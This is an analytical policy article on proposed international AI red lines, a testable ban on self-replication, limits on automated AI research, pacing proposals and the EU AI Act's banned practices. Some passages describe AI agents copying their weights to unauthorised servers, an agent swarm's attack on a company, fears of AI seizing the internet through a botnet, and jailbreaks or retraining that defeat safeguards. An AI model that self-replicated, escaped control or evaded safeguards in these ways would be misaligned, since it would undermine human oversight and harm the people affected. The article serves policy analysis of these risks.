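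Leaving the drafting to others also makes practical sense, because specialists in a dangerous field know better than campaigners which kinds of AI assistance matter. The organisers suggest that a red line could be based on the OPCW's March 2026 report on how people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

The signatures show agreement on the need for limits but not on where the limits belong. People who mainly want to ban autonomous weapons have endorsed the same sentence as people who mainly want to stop AI from improving itself. A government could endorse it too and then propose a line that its own companies are nowhere near crossing.

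The choice also left the hardest work to the diplomats, who had about fifteen months to do it. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda*, which CeSIA published in November 2025, defines fast international agreements as those that took less than two and a half years from a credible threat to a global treaty. The deadline was therefore very ambitious even by the campaign's own comparison. The organisers defended it by arguing that later action would leave less technical and political room for effective intervention.

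### Prohibitions, checks and an independent body

The organisers want any future treaty to have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body set up by the member states. Each country would write the prohibitions into its own law, and its regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would develop standard audits and independently check whether systems from any company or country complied. The organisers think the existing network of government AI safety institutes could do part of this work.

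They cite arms control to show that rivals can agree on red lines. States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. But the Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent, because it had no verification measures and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. When a reader raised this after the launch, the organisers replied that they had asked for verification and enforcement for that reason.

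They also cite the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. That example is less encouraging for AI, because a country that gives up landmines removes a danger from its own territory, but one that bans dangerous AI models is still exposed to those built in the United States and China.

Many of the experts The Future Society gathered in London in December 2025 feared that red lines would be "purely symbolic" without technical means of verification. They strongly supported compulsory independent testing before release. They also wanted developers to make cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records of a system's capabilities and constraints. These records would prevent a developer from quietly changing its account later, but they would not show that the original account was true, so outside tests would still be necessary.

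Another proposal from the London meeting would split testing between governments and private firms. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license independent organisations to certify models against it. A developer whose model failed could lose its licence to operate. Private laboratories certify electrical products in a similar way, but AI certifiers would need to not depend on the goodwill of the few companies they inspected.

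None of these arrangements settles what happens when a government shields its own developer. The Beijing scientists had proposed closing markets to countries with inadequate rules. This might work against a small country, but few governments could do without American or Chinese technology companies. The research agenda lists how to respond to a breach as an open question and mentions measures from taxes to the severe protective actions in some draft treaties.

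### The six domains

Between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, the organisers held six workshops in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. They report that the same six areas of risk came up every time. The table gives an example red line for each area, adapted from the campaign's website, and shows whether it limits use, capability or behaviour.

| Domain | Example of a limit | Falls on |
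|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Nobody may deploy a system that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction | Capability |
| Loss of control | Nobody may build a system that can replicate without authorisation, or one that people cannot shut down at once | Capability |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Nobody may release, without controls, an agent able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |
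| Lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody may use a weapon system to kill without meaningful human control | Use |
| Mass manipulation | Nobody may deploy a system that out-persuades human experts and use it to manipulate large populations | Capability and use |
| Children's safety | Nobody may use AI to create child abuse images or to draw children into hidden interactions | Use |

Red lines in the same domain can limit either behaviour or capability. For weapons of mass destruction, the London experts preferred a limit on behaviour: a system must never give instructions that would help an attacker. A developer could meet that limit by training a model to refuse, even if it had the relevant knowledge. The capability-based version in the table is stricter if regulators apply it to the model's underlying knowledge, because refusals, which a user might get round, would not be enough to comply. The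 campaign's website blurs this difference by describing the second half of its examples as limits on "behaviours", which it defines as what AI systems can do.

The choice affects which persuasive systems developers could release. Under the website's version, a developer could release an extraordinarily persuasive system as long as nobody used it to manipulate a large population. The version discussed in London would bar the system from public release once it had shown that it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatened people's autonomy. Regulators applying that version would have to decide how much persuasion is too much, and the London participants could not agree on what should count as "material" manipulation.

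The agreement on six domains gives diplomats subjects to put on the agenda, but it is weaker as evidence of a worldwide consensus. The organisers say the domains surfaced "independently" at each workshop, but the same campaign convened all six workshops and had already published examples of red lines. The London meeting produced two more domains that are missing from the common list: control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. The organisers name officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark among the attendees, but none from the American or Chinese government.

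### A testable ban on self-replication

Uncontrolled self-replication is one of the easier red lines to define because copying involves identifiable actions. The OECD-hosted essay contrasts it with power seeking, which is hard to tell apart from an AI system gathering resources for a legitimate task. The essay recommends first settling which cases are definitely acceptable and which are definitely not, then working through the cases in between until little doubt remains.

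An AI agent definitely crosses the line if it copies its own weights, the model's learned numbers, to a server it has rented without permission and starts running there. An engineer who installs the same model in a second data centre has done nothing wrong. Some ordinary practices fall between these two cases. A cloud service may start extra copies of a chatbot whenever traffic rises, following a setting an engineer chose months before. An agent may launch ten helpers running on the same model to finish a user's task sooner.

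The Beijing statement requires human "approval and assistance" for every copy, while the campaign's example requires only explicit authorisation. The cloud service arguably has approval, because the engineer chose the setting, but nobody assists when a new copy starts. The service could therefore comply with the campaign's wording but violate the Beijing statement.

The two texts also forbid systems that *can* replicate without approval, whereas the World Economic Forum article lists the act of unauthorised self-replication. A system that can copy itself with permission usually has the technical ability to do it without permission. Its training or the security around it prevents this, so a tester has to know whether to leave those safeguards on.

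A testable rule might therefore read: "With its normal safeguards in place, the system must not set up a working copy of its weights on any machine outside a list approved by the operator." The rule would also need to define "working copy", so that a developer could not claim that a slightly smaller or altered version doesn't count. The test instructions would specify the tools, money and time available to the system, and whether testers may try to trick it into copying itself.

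The regulator would then have to choose the highest replication rate a system could have and still pass. If a system replicates with probability p in each independent test, the chance of seeing no replication in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that p is below a limit L, a tester needs roughly 3/L tests with no replication. That is about 300 tests for a limit of 1 percent and about three million for a limit of one in a million. The research agenda cites civil aviation, where regulators limit catastrophic system failures to about one in a billion flight hours, as a standard worth reaching for extinction risks, but repeated testing alone could hardly show that a system meets it.

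Even three million clean tests would be weak evidence that a system could withstand a determined attacker. The OECD-hosted essay points out that random tests underestimate the danger because people deliberately search for jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a system's safeguards. Both the scientists and the essay call for developers to prove that a system is safe, but a precise rule can only show that it has failed.

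A more precise red line would still settle some disputes. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* appeared in December 2024, before the campaign began. When its claim came up in discussion of the call, the reply was that the paper had shown self-replication to be possible in principle, but that existing systems could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. The claim and the reply can both be true because the red line does not specify how hard the copying has to be.

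### What the organisers concede

The research agenda acknowledges several of the campaign's weaknesses. It calls the red lines that AI companies have set for themselves "often weak and/or vague", which lets a company reinterpret them when its next model is ready. It proposes merging the companies' thresholds into a common minimum that every major developer already accepts. This would make agreement easier, but a minimum drawn from weak thresholds could also be weak, so the agenda also calls for outside experts to propose stricter thresholds.

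The agenda also acknowledges that some red lines could do more harm than good. OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. The agenda considers that caution reasonable at the time, but says a ban on models as capable as GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. A campaign that raises the alarm too early may be ignored later. But the agenda expects no obvious warning before AI passes a point of no return, so a line drawn only after clear evidence of danger might come too late.

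One complaint about the call is that it mixes present and future harms. The text mentions mass unemployment, but none of the ten examples would prevent it, and it is hard to see what a red line against unemployment would forbid. The agenda suggests concentrating on red lines against severe international risks. That would make a treaty more manageable, but some signatories may have joined because of the harms it would leave out. Others wanted the call to explicitly oppose superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The organisers answered that a limit on self-improvement would cover the systems that lead to it.

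### The deadline

With weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories asked for. In July the organisers were still proposing two ways to meet the deadline. The General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could issue a ministerial statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty. Either would only begin the process, whereas the call was for limits that are operational and enforced by the deadline.

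AI red lines have gained support at the United Nations. In July 2026 the campaign group Global Partners Digital (2026) urged the chairs of the UN's new dialogue on AI governance to include red lines in its official results. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*) and for independent verification (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*).

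Governments have been more cautious. On 21 September, a day short of a year after the campaign began, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal asking UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. This covers much of the second and third parts of the organisers' design, but the appeal contains no list of prohibitions and is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that 22 political leaders backed it, with the United States, China, Britain and France absent. The organisers had named France's presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies as one of their opportunities for 2026.

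On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Even if states meet that timeline, the framework could arrive almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. Guterres asked for it to be based on principles and backed by independent oversight, but such a framework need not include any outright prohibition.

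The London experts had already doubted that a treaty was the best immediate goal. They favoured putting red lines into public purchasing rules, industry-specific regulations and model laws that countries could adapt. Schwab and colleagues, one of whom works at The Future Society, likewise argue that countries can close gaps in their own laws before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. A country could start by requiring outside tests and naming an authority that can act on the results, without waiting for the United States or China.

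## One proposed line examined: AI that improves AI without human direction

The Beijing scientists' first red line covers both AI that copies itself and AI that improves itself. Copying leaves a second set of weights on a machine, where an inspector might find it. But improvement comes from thousands of ordinary tasks, such as writing code, filtering data and choosing the next experiment, and developers have used AI for some of these for years. Anyone drafting this line therefore has to decide how much AI help to allow.

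### How progress could outrun oversight

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps its developer build a better system sooner, and the better system then helps even more. Testing may not speed up at the same rate. Suppose outside experts need three months to test whether a new model is safe. If the developer finishes one model a year, the experts can report long before the next one exists. If it finishes one every two months, a model will have helped build its successor before the experts have finished their tests.

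For now, human staff slow the process down. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an essay on the subject in June 2026. By then, Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Competition gives companies an obvious reason to remove this bottleneck.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He connected this with the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

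Much of this progress takes place out of public view. The nonprofit METR, which assesses what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that unreleased models were behind the company's recent acceleration. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover them.

### What 25 AI researchers thought of red lines

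Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about this risk and possible limits. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits.

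Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, often because computing power might run short. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on deployment, half expected companies to keep models that can automate research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release.

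The participants were divided on red lines, and even supporters saw three obstacles. One was that a precise threshold doesn't fully match the underlying risk, a familiar problem that a forecasting researcher at a nonprofit called "an inherent struggle".

A limit on self-improvement is hard to draft because no inspector can directly observe the danger, which is a runaway process in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than people can respond. A drafter might therefore forbid AI from running research projects alone, then narrow the ban to AI that can finish a 40-hour project without help, and finally to AI that scores 80 percent on a named set of such projects. The last version is easy to check, but a company whose model scores 79 percent could still start the runaway process by running ten thousand copies of it on shorter tasks. Meanwhile, a university running one copy of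 a model that scores 81 percent would be in breach.

Participants also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a limit. One frontier researcher expected that getting people to prove they were following such rules would be "a nightmare". Self-improvement is so loosely defined that it could include routine software optimisation. Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

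The third obstacle was timing and competition, since a limit can come too early as well as too late. A researcher at a frontier company thought AI might pass a fixed threshold without it mattering much, making the threshold look silly in hindsight.

Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research and more outside visibility into internal models. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds. Transparency would give governments evidence they now lack, but a duty to report would not by itself require a company to stop.

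The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through professional contacts or recommendations. The interviewer defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response", so some supporters may have meant a warning rather than a ban. The first author developed the categories alone and used Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR later measured, so they are better evidence about the problems of drafting a limit than about how close AI is to one.

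### Requiring a person's approval

The simplest wording would forbid AI from doing AI research without a person's approval. The developer would record who approved each experiment, code change and training run, and an outside auditor would check the records against what the computers had done.

A company could comply by having one manager approve a broad plan that lets AI agents run thousands of experiments within days. If the rule required separate approvals, the company could make each one very quick. If agents proposed 1,000 changes a day and ten engineers each spent eight hours reviewing them, each change would get less than five minutes. The records would show that every change was approved, even if nobody had understood the changes. The Beijing statement is stricter because it also requires human assistance, but an engineer who types the first instruction has arguably assisted.

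METR's findings suggest that Anthropic would pass this test. According to The Indian Express, human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant in a year when the company made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace. An approval rule would stop AI from acting entirely alone, but it would not necessarily slow progress.

### Capping the share of research that AI leads

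A cap would let AI lead some research but not most of it. Anthropic has published the kind of figure a cap would require. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that the company put the share led by Claude at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic measured its own research and used its own models to produce the ratings.

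A regulator could not simply adopt that number. Suppose Claude leads 260 of a company's 1,000 research tasks and the law sets a cap of 25 percent. The company could add 40 trivial tasks led by people, bringing the share down to 25 percent without changing anything Claude does. It could also record a task as led by a person because that person chose the topic. Even an accurate share would not measure the volume of automated research. If the research programme grew tenfold, a quarter of it would be more research than the whole of the old programme.

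The share also doesn't measure how much each task matters. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said one of METR's conclusions was that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A cap on the share could therefore halt a company whose AI leads a lot of minor work and permit one whose AI leads a few decisive projects. To prevent this, independent assessors would have to define the tasks, weight them by importance and examine a sample themselves.

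### Acting when progress doubles in speed

Another wording would require a halt or an outside review once AI progress reached twice its earlier speed. This is closer to the actual worry because it applies to the pace of progress, however a company divides the work between people and machines. But someone would have to decide how to measure capability, which earlier period to use for comparison and how long the doubling must last.

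METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much depends on those choices. The table lists METR's estimates and an earlier one from Anthropic, all as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The first three rows compare the current pace of improvement with the pace before October 2025.

| What the estimate covers | Who made it | Result |
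|---|---|---|
| Progress, without METR's data on newer unreleased models | Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Progress on Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models | METR | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Overall progress on well-defined tasks | METR | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Employees' own productivity with the newest internal model | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 times |

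METR treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic reported alongside Claude Opus 5.5 that its pace had not shown a sustained doubling. Both of METR's estimated ranges include a factor of two, so they are compatible with Anthropic's finding and with its opposite.

A company could stay below the line by leaving its newest models out of the calculation, choosing a period of faster growth for comparison, or insisting that a doubling had not lasted long enough. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement.

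A rule about acceleration caused by AI would trigger later than a rule about acceleration in general. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, compared with 1.9 times from all causes.

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic would probably not be in breach of the approval rule. It would be narrowly in breach of a 25 percent cap, and it would be unclear whether it was in breach under a doubling trigger.

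Outsiders cannot settle it either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but reasonably argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to achieve it. An inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

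Access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Proposals to pace automated research

In a June essay, Anthropic called for a verifiable worldwide way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that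 the signatories did not ask for a pause.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the signatories' reasoning that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical or political means to slow frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing although all would do better by cooperating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind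 three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing.

In his September essay, Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought that with current models, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

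Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a "speed limit" on self-improvement. A significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models until after a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that safety work is exempt and that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

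A waiting period is easier to verify than the other wordings, because an inspector mainly needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model to develop its successor. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, so they could check these dates there.

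The weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make a series of small internal upgrades, none significant alone, and use each immediately. It could also describe research as safety work when the results would improve capabilities too. The law would need to require companies to compare each upgrade with the last model that had completed its waiting period, so that small improvements were counted together.

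Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long the waiting period would delay AI progress. He generously assumed that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In his model's median result, AI fully automated AI research about two months later than it otherwise would have, and could do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. With a 14-day wait throughout the same period, the delays were about two and four weeks, respectively. These forecasts are highly uncertain, but the delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and prefers limits on the computation that companies devote to AI research.

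### Opposition to slowing down

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed. Meta also objected. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump's objection has some force. Amodei himself thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of two to five months could use up from a sixth to most of that lead. Amodei wants to protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and guarding models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But those measures make China less likely to cooperate. Alberto quotes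 the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that such a law would let the leading companies write rules that keep out competitors, and that Amodei had said nothing about controlling the officials in charge. Congressman Greg Casar, by contrast, thinks the plan is too weak, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

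According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, the chances of a law may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although Trump could veto it. For now, the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it at any time. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

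## The European Union's list of banned AI practices

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike Anthropic's voluntary wait. It applies to everyone who sells AI systems in the EU or uses them there professionally. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, confirms that this includes providers from outside the EU.

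Article 5, the best-known binding list of AI prohibitions, has ten entries. The first eight have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, added the last two, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm |
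| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same harm requirement |
| Scoring people by their social behaviour or character | Only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Software may support a human assessment based on objective facts |
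| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Only untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety purposes |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people in public places in real time for law enforcement, for example by their faces | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
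| Generating realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | Providers with adequate safeguards |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Providers with adequate safeguards; police work and safety testing |

Few of the EU's prohibitions are red lines in the strict sense, because most allow exceptions. Schwab and colleagues class 90 percent of them as conditional. For example, police may use live facial recognition to find an abducted child if national law allows it and a court or independent authority has approved. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours.

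The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. This limits the penalties under the newest bans, which cover apps that digitally undress people, because a small firm can run such an app. A firm with €2 million in annual turnover would risk a fine of at most €140,000.

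### One ban, clause by clause

Early in 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, to remove clothes from photographs of real people. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X, and in June the European Parliament approved a ban, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act as Article 5(1)(ba). The regulation's recitals, the paragraphs before the legal text, explain how far the ban extends.

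The first clause forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain AI systems, but not their development. The recitals confirm that a company may build a system technically capable of making such images.

The ban covers only realistic images, video, audio or similar material, so it excludes cartoons. The material must also show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show that person in sexually explicit activity. One of the Grok images that caused the outrage put Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so the ban would probably not cover such an image.

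The ban applies only if the person has not given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to the generation or manipulation itself, so agreeing to be in a holiday photograph is not enough. The recitals make one exception for doctors, who may use such images to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent.

Most of the difficulty is in a separate paragraph, 1a, which limits when a provider breaks the ban. A provider does so if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose, as with a dedicated undressing app. A provider of a general image generator can also break it, but only if three things are true:

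- The forbidden output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

This second route bases the ban partly on what a system can do. A regulator can test a generator before anyone complains and act if it produces the images with its safeguards on. But the provider may sell a system with the underlying ability if its safeguards are good enough. The rule that experts discussed in London would bar public deployment of any advanced system able to produce child abuse images. That rule is stricter if regulators disregard safeguards when judging what a system can produce.

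Under the recitals, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output. The law does not specify what failure rate is low enough. If users make a million attempts a day and the safeguards stop 99.99 percent of them, the system still produces 100 forbidden images a day. Users can also download an open-weight model and retrain it on explicit pictures until it stops refusing. Whether the provider is responsible may depend on whether a regulator considers that retraining a "significant technical modification". Legislators have in effect put a flexible standard inside a fixed rule, so the requirement can tighten as safeguards improve, but companies cannot be sure what it is today.

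The test is simpler for deployers, the Act's word for those who use an AI system. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional activity. On that reading, a pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is subject to criminal law rather than the AI Act, though the Act still applies to the company that sold him the app.

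The final exception, in paragraph 1b, covers editing that neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of a sexual act. Someone can brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background without breaking this ban.

The ban on child sexual abuse material uses the same tests for providers and users, but it doesn't depend on consent or require an identifiable person. It exempts people with a defence under national law, such as investigators. The recitals extend this exemption to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Otherwise, checking whether a generator broke the ban could itself have breached it.

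### The first day of the new bans

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both bans took effect on 2 December. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. The Commission used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. That law is better suited to the purpose because an app store or search engine that leads people to an undressing app is not necessarily selling or using it in the AI Act's sense.

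The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible on the first day of the ban, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, was therefore premature in saying that lawmakers were now "stopping it at source". One day is too short to judge enforcement, although the operators had known the date since July. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate.

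Responsibility for enforcing the bans is split between the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national regulators. The AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms, so it is responsible for Grok on X. National regulators, the weakest part of the system, are responsible for the plainest breaches of the ban, which are dedicated undressing sites that run on somebody else's model. When the bans began, more than a year after the deadline for appointing a regulator, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed one, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

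The AI Office has strong formal powers. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and order a company to give them access to an AI system and explain it. A company that refuses an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings. It may also close a case by making the company's promises legally binding. Members of the public can complain to the authorities or go to court.

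The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The guidelines may settle some of the questions about safeguards, but companies already have to comply with the bans.

### Risk management for the most capable models

None of the ten entries deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks on power grids or loss of control. The ban on manipulation comes closest to one of the red-line campaign's catastrophic domains, but it requires a link to significant harm and sets no limit on how persuasive a system may be. The entries overwhelmingly concern current uses of AI on individuals who could in principle complain.

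The Act covers more general dangers in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

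These duties don't bar a model from the market because of any particular test result. If a developer finds that its model can help a novice make a nerve agent, it has to reduce the risk, but the Act doesn't set a limit on how much risk may remain. The EU's more detailed code of practice covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It commits developers not to proceed when they judge the risk unacceptable, but lets them set the level they will accept.

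Schwab and colleagues also question the code's legal weight. Developers may rely on it to show compliance, but only a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised) creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code apply to everyone, so the most detailed requirements bind only the companies that signed the code.

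The Commission has been able to enforce this chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, or it can restrict the model's sale. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for neglecting a catastrophic risk, less than the €1.4 billion maximum it would face for illegally using AI to read its employees' emotions.

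The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market is the closest the EU comes to prohibiting dangerous capabilities. But the Commission decides case by case, so developers cannot know beforehand which capabilities would lead it to withdraw a model. The chapter's duties also apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and may not cover models kept for internal research, such as the unreleased ones behind Anthropic's recent acceleration.

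To use these powers well, the Commission needs people who can evaluate frontier models. METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's research, has a contract to help the AI Office develop methods for assessing loss of control. The contract is one of five for outside help with systemic risks. The Commission also needs the will to act against powerful American companies. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues set out to test, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

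### Why capability bans seldom become law

The EU is not unusual in banning uses of AI but only supervising capabilities. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya and Japan. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They accepted only original texts, including laws, unpassed bills and strategies, and recorded where they looked for a rule and found none. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

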